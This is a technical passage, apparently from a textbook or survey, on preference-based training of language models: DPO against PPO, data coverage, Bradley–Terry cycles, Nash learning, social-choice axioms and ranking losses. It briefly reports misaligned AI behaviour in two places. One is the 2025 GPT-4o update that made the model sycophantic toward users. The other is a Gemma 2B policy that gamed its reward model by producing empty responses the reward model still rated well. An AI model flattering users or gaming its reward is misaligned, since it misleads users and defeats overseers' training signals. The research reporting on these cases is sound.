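As the Bradley–Terry section showed, comparisons can't determine a response's reward relative to the others unless they link it to them, directly or through other responses. If the data has a million comparisons of B with C and none that include A, the loss is the same whether A's reward is −10 or 10. Any reward that DPO or a reward model gives A comes from the same weights that the model uses to score B and C.

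Coverage measures how serious this problem is. If $\mu$ is the distribution of responses in the data, Raheja and Pochhi define coverage by a bound on

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right] \le C$$

Global coverage requires the bound to hold for every policy, while partial coverage requires it only for the best policy. For example, if A makes up 1% of the data and B and C make up 49.5% each, the average ratio is 3.9 for the best policy at beta = 1. For a policy that always writes A, it is 100. If the data contains no A, the average ratio is infinite for any policy that ever writes A.

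*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which DPO can favour a response that is missing from the preference data. The reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain only one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. Any policy that never writes the second response minimises the DPO loss, including one that writes the third 90% of the time. PPO cannot produce that policy because the KL penalty would be infinite. Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty would be finite but still large. If the reference probability of the third response were 0.001, the penalty would be about 6 nats.

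Raheja and Pochhi review a theorem that offline losses such as DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. They attribute this to exploration, but that can't be the whole reason, because a reward model's score for response A is also a guess if the model learned from the same pairs. The other difference is PPO's KL penalty on the policy's own responses, which discourages moving towards A even when the reward model scores A too highly.

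Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) uses this second difference. It applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on new responses, which need no labels. The last section began with two policies that had the same DPO loss. HyPO would favor the helpful one, which moved probability to C, because its divergence from the reference model is 0.13 nats, compared with 0.34 nats for the harmful one, which moved probability to A.

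Another approach keeps the data fixed and gives less weight to pairs that the current policy is unlikely to generate. Song (2026) lists several versions in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*. These versions reduce the influence of irrelevant responses but can't supply relevant ones missing from the data.

### PPO against DPO on the same task

Much of the difference between PPO and DPO in Xu and colleagues' results came from the data, although they concluded that PPO consistently beats DPO. The table is for Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset in which the more helpful response wins if both are safe, and the safer one wins otherwise. Separate models measured safety and helpfulness.

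| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after supervised training on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Using a different starting model and fewer pairs closed 92% of the safety gap between DPO and PPO, with no change to the loss. Helpfulness fell in the fourth row because it had decided the winner only in pairs where both responses were safe. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but remained much less helpful.

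On the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF, DPO scored 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718 under an outside reward model. Iteration closed about three fifths of the gap between DPO and PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 42% of comparisons with DPO and lost 30%, and won 36% of comparisons with iterative DPO and lost 28%. The rest were ties.

The programming results depend heavily on how well the researchers set up PPO. On introductory problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% after supervised training, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO. With the first PPO setup, it solved only 18.0%, fewer than with DPO. Rescaling the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy produced the improvement. With a 7-billion-parameter model, supervised training slightly beat even the improved PPO, although the paper's abstract says PPO won in all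 cases.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made a cleaner comparison by starting both methods from the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, and training them on the same pairs from five datasets. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO. It was 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Changing the dataset while keeping PPO moved the average from 55.9 to 62.2, a difference of 6.3 points.

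The last section ended with this study's figures of 8% for better data and 2.5% for PPO. The first is the largest gain over the starting model in instruction following and truthfulness, while the second is PPO's largest lead over DPO in mathematics, so they don't measure the same thing. Comparing 6.3 with 0.7 is fairer, though it still compares a range with an average. That comparison leaves little doubt that a developer with a poor dataset should replace it before changing the algorithm.

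Using a better reward model, with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, raised PPO's score on school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

### The same loss with new and fixed responses

PPO and DPO differ in several ways, including the loss, the separate reward model and the source of the responses. To focus on the responses, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss for both online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They relabeled four public datasets using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters. They trained the offline policies directly on those pairs. They trained the online policies on responses those policies generated, labeled by a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs.

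At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons against a fixed opponent than the offline policies did. Their peak win rate was also higher on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

The advantage of online training seems to depend on when the policy sees each pair as well as on what the pair contains. Tang and colleagues tested whether coverage explains the advantage, since an online policy sees many responses that the fixed dataset lacks. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. Although this policy saw the same responses with the same labels, it did little better than ordinary offline training on three datasets. On the fourth, from Chatbot Arena (LM Arena's earlier name), it came close to the online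 result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. Full shuffling can put pairs from late in the run first, when the policy would rarely write such responses, and leave early pairs until the policy no longer makes the mistakes they show.

Better responses didn't help much either. When the final online policies wrote both responses in every pair, an offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting model. Using responses close to those the starting model would write did help.

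The offline policies' implicit rewards ranked 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with less than 50% for the online policies. The online policies still wrote better responses, which supports the earlier finding that ranking accuracy is a poor measure of response quality.

The policies had only 770 million parameters in most runs, and no person judged the results. The online policies' judge was also more accurate than the offline policies' implicit rewards, but that can't explain the shuffling result because the shuffled pairs kept the judge's labels. The judge became less accurate as the online policies moved away from its training data, so new responses don't prevent over-optimization.

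Recent results are mixed. In Li's school-mathematics experiments, one version of GRPO came first with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it scored slightly below the best offline methods, at 46 times the cost. Li suggests that only the larger model solved enough problems to learn from its own successes. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) compares GRPO with an offline form of DPO that takes its pairs from groups of scored responses. GRPO showed signs of instability when the reward combined several parts. With a single reward, the gap between the two methods disappeared. The offline responses came from a fixed copy of the starting model, the kind of data that worked best for Tang and colleagues.

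### Which pairs are worth labeling

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to label the most informative pairs first, which seems sensible when labels are expensive. The experiments used online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. They compared choosing pairs at random with a method that first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. Both methods used the same number of labels and 625 training steps, with three runs per setting.

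The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 7B, after training, beat its starting model on general instructions. The model that labeled the pairs also judged the results.

| Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Random selection did better than active selection with all three judges. Each cycle of selection and training took 9 seconds with random selection and 181 with active selection. The extra computing time would matter less if people supplied the labels, since their time costs far more, but active selection would still have to improve the results.

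The experiment is a weak test of active selection in general because its rule favors pairs with large gaps. By the measure from the Bradley–Terry section, $p(1-p)$, the most informative pairs are those with the smallest gaps, provided that the responses differ in substance. Oh and colleagues did not test a rule that favors small gaps.

One suggested benefit of active selection is that it may at least prevent collapse. Gemma 2B, trained for harmlessness with a weak judge, lost an average of 12.4 points on general benchmarks with random pairs and 0.4 with active selection. But Llama 3.2 3B, trained on general instructions with the same judge, gained 1.1 points with random pairs and lost 9.4 with active selection. The spread between runs suggests that one bad run out of three accounts for much of each large loss, so neither result is good evidence.

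In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study how to use pairs that already have labels. They measured each pair's margin as the difference between AI judges' ratings of its two responses. When they trained models with DPO on sets of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the sets with smaller margins gave worse results. Their method, MixDPO, therefore starts with DPO on the large-margin pairs. It then trains on the preferred responses from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest margins as demonstrations, ignoring the rejected responses.

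With Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.4% for DPO to 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended instructions, the score fell from 20.4% to 16.6%, although the abstract describes the improvement as consistent. When Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from a margin of 0.5 to 1, the AlpacaEval score dropped to 6.5%, worse than DPO.

They say that the demonstrations counteract DPO's tendency towards long responses. But MixDPO's unadjusted win rate was 36.7%, more than twice its adjusted rate, which suggests that its responses were still long.

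The two studies don't conflict. Oh and colleagues used the policy's own implicit rewards to choose pairs before anyone had labeled them. Pang and colleagues sorted labeled pairs by a judge's ratings, which a developer doesn't have when deciding what to label. MixDPO also makes little use of the labels on close pairs. If two responses are almost equally good, either would probably serve as a demonstration, though the experiment didn't try the rejected ones. A close pair may therefore be useful for its text rather than its label, and there would be little reason to pay for the label.

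### Errors that labelers share

The agreement in the summary project is consistent with each person independently labeling 84% of pairs correctly. At that rate, a majority vote of three people would be right on 93% of pairs. The same money would buy single labels for three times as many pairs, which is often better because training averages out independent errors. Song warns that people often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits what any reward model can learn from their choices.

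Collecting more votes or more pairs does not remove errors that most labelers make in the same direction. Training Tülu 2 with DPO on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes lowered its safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues take this as a sign that the site's volunteers prefer more toxic responses. The volunteers may simply dislike refusals, which could also lower the score.

Flattery is a related problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and a small user trial had given good results,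 although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

Users who give a thumbs-up see only one response, with no plainer alternative beside it, and most users don't vote at all. The incident therefore shows a danger of user feedback in general, but not how often people choose the more flattering of two responses. Comparisons could have the same problem where users judge answers to their own questions, as on Chatbot Arena, though a paid labeler reading a stranger's prompt has less reason to enjoy any praise in the response.

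### AI judges and the order of the responses

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges because the models are cheaper. Song's survey describes how these judges commonly favor longer responses, responses from their own model family, and whichever response comes first.

Order bias is the easiest to correct. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model but adds 1 to the reward of the first response. The judge prefers C to B with probability 0.88 when C comes first and 0.50 when C comes second. If the order is random, C wins 69% of the time, close to the unbiased 73%. But if the program always lists one model's responses first, the labels will be biased toward that model.

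A common remedy for order bias is to ask for each judgment twice, once in each order, and keep only the pairs where the same response wins both times. If the two judgments are independent, half the pairs in this example are kept, and C wins 88% of them. The order bias cancels exactly, but the reward gap that fits these labels is 2 instead of 1, so training on them has the same effect as halving beta.

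Swapping the order of the responses doesn't correct for length bias, because the longer response is longer in both positions. It also doesn't help when the judge belongs to the same model family as one of the two writers, so Song recommends judges from other families. Combining several judges helps only if their biases differ.

Oh and colleagues recorded an extreme case of a policy exploiting its reward model. They trained Gemma 2B with Beaver, a reward model built for safety, and checked 16 responses at intervals. The average length fell from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps, and by step 500 all 16 were empty. Beaver still scored the trained model above its starting point more than 70% of the time. On-policy sampling did not help, because Beaver evaluated the empty responses and rated them favorably.

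### Pairwise training beside checkable answers

Open models still use pairwise training alongside training on checkable answers. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 in November 2025 after three stages of instruction training: demonstrations, DPO, and reinforcement learning that relied largely on checkable answers. For the DPO stage, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model generated the preferred responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one generated the rejected ones. This is the strong-and-weak arrangement described in the Bradley–Terry section, which doesn't require judging each pair individually.

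Offline pairs are also attractive when each response is expensive to produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent for long research tasks, trained with DPO to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. After supervised training, the model attempted each task several times. The researchers paired each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest and kept only the pairs whose scores differed, up to four per task. This produced about 21,000 pairs.

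The Roblox project also used a numerical reward to pick the winner of each pair. None of these three projects relied on people choosing between two responses at the DPO stage. Researchers originally used comparisons because people find them easier than scoring, but that reason doesn't apply when a program already provides the scores. The pairs are still useful there because DPO can train on them without generating new responses at every step. The companies behind the leading closed models publish much less about their training, so these examples may not be typical of the largest systems.

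## Preferences that no single reward can represent

A cycle in people's preferences violates the Bradley–Terry assumption that each response has a single reward. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. Three different situations can produce this pattern.

An inconsistent labeler can produce cyclic preferences. If someone ranks three responses A, B, C on one day, B, C, A on the next and C, A, B on the day after, they prefer A to B on two of the three days, and likewise B to C and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes the same effect in language models, where samples that each follow a consistent order can form a cycle when combined.

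A single person's preferences can also be cyclic. Someone might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for length, and give the same answers every time, apart from occasional slips.

Finally, three people may each hold a different one of the three orders above. Each person's preferences are consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

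These situations look the same in a dataset with one anonymous judgement per pair. Researchers could distinguish them by asking each person about all three pairs several times. Someone with cyclic preferences would repeat the cycle, an inconsistent person would change their answers, and people who merely disagree would each keep to their own order. The difference matters because more labels will average out random slips but won't settle a disagreement.

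### What Bradley–Terry does with a cycle

If people compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are all equal, and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair. A's wins over B then push A's reward up by 0.167, and its losses to C push it down by 0.167. The pushes on B and C cancel in the same way, so the rewards stay equal. Because the loss is convex, no other rewards would give a lower one. This is the closest Bradley–Terry model to the data, but its average loss of 0.693 is no better than random guessing. The true probabilities would give 0.637.

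When the rewards are equal, only the KL penalty affects the policy, so the best policy is the reference model. If that model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a policy that always writes C beats it 53% of the time. Without the penalty, always writing A would earn the same reward as any other policy, even though C beats A 67% of the time.

### Predicting the winner without a reward

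A network can avoid the problem by reading both responses and predicting which one wins. But comparing 16 responses with each other takes 120 runs, and the prediction may depend on which response comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that reads each response once and gives it a list of numbers instead of a single reward. With two numbers per response, $v = (v_1, v_2)$, the model is

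$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(v_1 v'_2 - v_2 v'_1\big)$$

Swapping the responses changes the sign of the score, so the two probabilities add up to one. If every response has the numbers $(r, 1)$, the score is $r - r'$, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The two numbers define an arrow. For arrows of equal length, the score is the squared length times the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart and each has a squared length of 0.80, the score of A against B is 0.80 × 0.866 = 0.693, and $\sigma(0.693)$ is two thirds. B against C and C against A have the same angle and so the same probability, which reproduces the cycle exactly. With longer lists of numbers, the score is the sum of several such scores.

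To test this, Zhang and colleagues built artificial cycles from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The general model predicted 100% of the choices, and a Bradley–Terry reward model predicted between 50% and 63% across the four datasets. A reward model puts the three responses in a cycle in a fixed order, which gets at most two of the three pairs right, so it could score at most about 67%. Three of its four results were close to that limit, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as guessing at random.

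On RewardBench, the best general model scored 82.3% with Gemma 2B, compared with 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. These gains can't come from representing cycles, because RewardBench tests only whether a model ranks a good response above a bad one. Those pairs contain no cycles, so some set of rewards would get every pair right. The extra numbers may instead help by making the network easier to train.

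*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the general model gives each response two numbers, no response can beat every member of a cycle. An arrow beats only the arrows in the half-circle ahead of it, and A, B and C never fit into one half-circle. Longer lists of numbers help, but the paper proves that for any fixed length, there will still be some cycle whose members no single response can all beat. Its hybrid model adds an ordinary reward difference to the cyclic score, so an excellent response can win by having a high reward.

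| Average on RewardBench 2 | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model, best size | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid, best size | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The differences for Llama are probably too small to mean anything. Huang and colleagues removed a constraint from the larger version of the hybrid to show that the constraint was useful, but the score rose to 71.3%, higher than that of any complete version.

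### A policy that no other policy beats

A preference model without rewards needs a different training objective, because there is no reward to maximise. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat training as a game between two policies. Each writes a response, and the one whose response people prefer wins. The chance that $\pi$ beats $\pi'$ is

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

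Training looks for the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This policy is a Nash equilibrium of the game. No opponent beats it more than half the time, and such a policy always exists, even when the preferences contain cycles. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), which develops another algorithm for the same goal, traces the idea to work on voting from the 1960s onwards.

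We can solve the cycle for this policy by hand. Let $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ be its probabilities. An opponent that always writes A beats B two thirds of the time, beats C one third of the time and draws even with A, so it wins with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p_A + \tfrac{2}{3}p_B + \tfrac{1}{3}p_C = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}(p_B - p_C)$$

This is at most one half only if $p_B \le p_C$. An opponent that always writes B gives $p_C \le p_A$ in the same way, and one that always writes C gives $p_A \le p_B$. All three conditions can hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the policy writes each response a third of the time.

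Munos and colleagues argue that this solution suits a divided population better than a reward does. If one group in such a cycle becomes slightly larger, one response gets a slightly higher reward, and a policy that maximises reward will produce only that response. A small change the other way makes it switch completely to another response. The Nash policy changes only gradually. However, their comparison leaves out the KL penalty, which would also keep a small difference in reward from changing the reward-maximising policy by more than a little.

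In practice, Nash learning also uses a KL penalty. With beta at 0.1 and the reference model above, the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.46, 0.24 and 0.30, so the reference model still has a large influence.

The obvious way to find the equilibrium is self-play, where the policy trains against its own current version, but this can go round in circles. A policy that mostly writes A learns to write C, which beats A, then B, which beats C, and then A again. The algorithm of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD, makes the opponent a mixture of the current policy and the reference model. For each pair of responses, it updates the policy in the direction

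$$\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)\left(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y$ comes from the policy and $y'$ from the opponent. This is a policy gradient with the chance of winning in place of the reward. For policies that can assign any probabilities, they prove that the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

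Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. The best of six versions beat a policy trained with a reward model 60% of the time, and the other five won between 28% and 56%. Against the same policy, plain self-play won 49%, and a policy trained only to beat the starting model won 15%. They say these results don't show either approach to be superior, since the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality.

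Zhang and colleagues compared a general preference model with a Bradley–Terry model more closely, using each to train Llama 3 8B with the same self-play algorithms. In all four comparisons from the last round, the general model gave a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but a lower one after adjustment for length. In the most extreme case, responses averaged 3,249 tokens with the general model and 1,969 with Bradley–Terry. Training with the general model seems to have made the policy write longer responses, an effect unrelated to cycles in preferences.

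### How common cycles are

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward can reproduce the order of the majority's preferences unless those preferences contain a cycle. It also proves that with three or more labelers, under a standard random model of rankings, a cycle is almost certain when there are many responses. If three people rank three responses at random, the majority's preferences form a cycle one time in 18. Twenty responses contain 1,140 groups of three, so there will nearly always be at least one cycle, but about 94% of the groups won't have one. Cycles are probably rarer in practice, because real people agree more than random rankings do.

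Most measured cycle rates come from language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports cycles in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Noise alone could explain rates like these. A judge who tosses a coin for each pair produces a cycle 25% of the time. Even a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, produces one 13% of the time when judging each pair once.

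*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also suggests that many cycles are mistakes. Across 20 language models, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 on one set of questions. Models with a strong bias toward the first or second option listed were more likely to have cycles. None of this evidence shows how often people have cyclic preferences about responses. Most preference datasets can't show this either, because they don't include one person's choices on all three pairings of the same three responses.

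*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) gives a statistical test for departures from the Bradley–Terry model, but a departure doesn't prove that the preferences contain a cycle (see the Bradley–Terry section).

The usual reply that a single reward is good enough in practice therefore seems right for cycles. Bradley–Terry does about as well as the general model on RewardBench 2 with an 8-billion-parameter network, and the measured cycles look largely like noise. Where people's preferences do form a cycle, the responses are often close in quality, so it matters little which one is chosen. The reply is much weaker for disagreement, which can cause problems even without a cycle.

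### Disagreement and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the training data, such as the labeler's identity, their mood, or the instructions they received.

With unlimited data, equally common pairs and a reward that can be set independently for each response, Bradley–Terry training provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. Suppose 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B then gets the highest reward, with an average win rate of 70% to A's 60%, even though most people prefer A to B.

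| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.31 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.62 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −0.93 |

Most people prefer A to both other responses, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

B may well be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last. But its win depends on C, which everyone agrees is worse than B. If we remove C from the data, A gets the higher reward. A also wins if nearly all the comparisons are between A and B. A's supporters can exploit the rule too, by claiming to like B least, which lowers B's average to 40% and makes A win.

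The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so trade-offs between people raise the same problem that Whitfill and Slocum found in trade-offs between prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college. Suppose mentioning the grant makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 10 points each. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but responses that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

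Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always use comparisons with hidden context to rank responses by their average value. But Bradley–Terry training does rank them correctly if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each response independently.

### Learning a range of rewards

Their partial remedy is to have the reward model output a distribution of rewards for each response. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about it. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the chance that $y$ beats $y'$ is

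$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right)$$

Another version divides the reward scale into steps and outputs a probability for each.

The researchers trained both reward models on HH-RLHF, where some labelers chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The combined data don't show which criterion each labeler used. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one.

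| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution in steps, average reward | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution in steps, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the average of the distribution made the model less safe than the standard one. The improvement came from scoring each response by the bottom of its range, which penalises anything some labelers strongly disliked. The experiment didn't train a policy on these scores.

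This kind of caution suits safety, where one serious objection should often be enough, but it wouldn't help the poorer students in the example above. The bottom of the range for mentioning the grant is −1, while leaving it out scores 0, so the cautious rule also leaves the grant out.

### Testing the rule against axioms

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It often judges a method by axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable method should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward learning against two of them:

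- **Pareto optimality.** If everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express that ranking, the rewards follow it.

The example with 60% and 40% violates the majority axiom, because the majority's ranking is A, B, C but the rewards put B first. Bradley–Terry fitting does satisfy Pareto optimality when each response has its own free reward and all pairs are equally common. Ge and colleagues prove that it fails both axioms when rewards must be a weighted sum of fixed features, even if every person ranks all the responses. The same is true of a broad family of other convex losses.

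A single reward fitted to people's preferences can reverse a preference that everyone shares. Suppose A, B and C have (length, warmth) values of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Sixty percent of people give length a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 4, so they rank A, B, C. The other 40% give length a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 0, so they rank C, B, A. A fourth option, D, is 0.01 shorter than C and 0.005 warmer. Everyone prefers D to C, the first group because it is warmer and the second because it is shorter. But fitting a single reward to all the pairs gives weights of about 0.19 for length and 0.13 for warmth, which rank D below C.

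The gap between the two rewards is only about 0.001, so this mistake would hardly affect a policy. The proof by Ge and colleagues also relies on responses that are nearly identical. The proof shows that the method offers no guarantee, but it doesn't show that large violations are common. Real reward models can adjust their features during training, while the theorem covers only fixed features.

Counting only which side has the majority on each pair restores majority consistency, but every such method fails Pareto optimality in this setting. Ge and colleagues therefore design a rule that meets both axioms. It scores each response by how many others it beats by a majority, then fills the ranking from the top, choosing at each position the highest-scoring remaining response that the features allow and never overruling a unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical and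 that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods.

### Representing groups in proportion

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that training on a reward and Nash learning can both ignore a large minority. If A and B are the only possible responses, 51% of people prefer A, and there is no KL penalty, a model trained by either method always writes A. They propose as an axiom that each response should appear at least roughly as often as people rank it first. Another axiom limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

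Picking a person at random and writing their favorite response would meet both conditions, but pairwise data don't reveal how many people have each favorite. If half of a population ranks the responses A, B, C and half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but then A is nobody's favorite.

The data do set an upper limit. The share of people who rank a response first can't exceed its lowest win rate against any other response. Kim and colleagues make the policy proportional to these limits:

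$$\pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_{y'} u(y')}, \qquad u(y) = \min_{y' \ne y} P(y \succ y')$$

For the population split 60% to 40%, the limits are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Without a KL penalty, the methods give three different policies.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Bradley–Terry reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional policy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Here the proportional policy matches people's first choices exactly. In the cycle, it produces each response a third of the time, as Nash learning does. Kim and colleagues also prove that no method can both guarantee proportional representation and always choose a response that beats every other by a majority.

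In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, recommendations from the proportional policy beat randomly chosen films 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the reward-based policy and 77% for Nash learning. But the proportional policy recommended every film that was someone's favorite at least 49% as often as its share of first choices. The other two methods never recommended some of the favorites.

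Training Qwen 2.5 3B on responses in different styles gave less clear results. The least represented group's share was 38% of its proportional level with DPO and 50% with the method, while the win rate against the starting model fell slightly, from 84.8% to 84.0%. For responses aimed at different levels of expertise, the share rose only from 13% to 14%. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and sorted the responses into groups, so these figures don't measure how well the method represents real people.

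With the 60% and 40% groups, the proportional policy also gives a randomly chosen person their favorite response less often (52% of the time) than a policy that always writes A (60%). Under the proportional policy, people in both groups sometimes get the response they like less. A system that knows which group a user belongs to can do better by writing A for one group and B for the other.

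## Pairwise preferences in ranking systems

Search engines and recommenders already give different people different results. They sort candidate items using a ranker, a model that scores each item for a query or user. The items, such as products, films or web pages, exist before anyone searches. A fast first stage, the retriever, usually narrows millions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand, and the ranker scores only those.

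Preference training is easier for ranking systems than for text generation. A program can list every candidate, so training doesn't require an infeasible sum over all possible responses, and the ranker can't produce an unforeseen output. But people look mostly at the top of a list, so mistakes there matter much more than mistakes lower down. Much of the training data also comes from users who saw only what an earlier ranker showed them.

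### A ranker outputs the reward itself

In 2005, Chris Burges and colleagues published RankNet, a method for training a neural network to rank search results from pairs. If item $d^+$ should rank above item $d^-$ for a query $q$, and $f$ is the network's score, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(f(q,d^+) - f(q,d^-)\big)$$

This is the same Bradley–Terry loss used to train reward models, which rank responses to a prompt by reward just as a ranking system ranks items for a query by score.

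As with rewards, only the differences between scores for the same query are meaningful, so a shop can't use a fixed cut-off score to hide poor matches unless training also used absolute labels.

A ranker outputs its score directly, so it doesn't need DPO's implicit reward. Xue, Liu and Hu (2026) point out in *ZOOWORK-SHOPRANKER* that DPO then reduces to the loss above, without a reference model. They used this loss to train ShopRanker, a family of product rankers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each is a language model given a query, a product description and the question of whether the product is relevant. Its score is the network's raw output for "yes" as the next token minus its raw output for "no". Computing this score doesn't require generating any text.

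The reference model also limits how far the policy drifts during training. A ranker can't degenerate into broken text, but it can lose what it had learned about relevance. To guard against this, Xue and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and mixed in general search data.

### From a fixed order to a policy

A program that sorts items by score returns the same order every time. This is a poor policy for reinforcement learning, because a small change in the scores usually doesn't change the order, so there is no gradient. The KL divergence between two fixed orders is also useless as a penalty, since it is zero if they match and infinite if they don't.

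The Plackett–Luce model solves both problems by making the order random. It picks the first item with probability proportional to $e$ raised to its score, then picks the second from the remaining items in the same way, and so on. For items $d_1, \dots, d_m$ with scores $f_1, \dots, f_m$, the probability of that exact order is

$$P(d_1 \succ d_2 \succ \dots \succ d_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{m} e^{f_j}}$$

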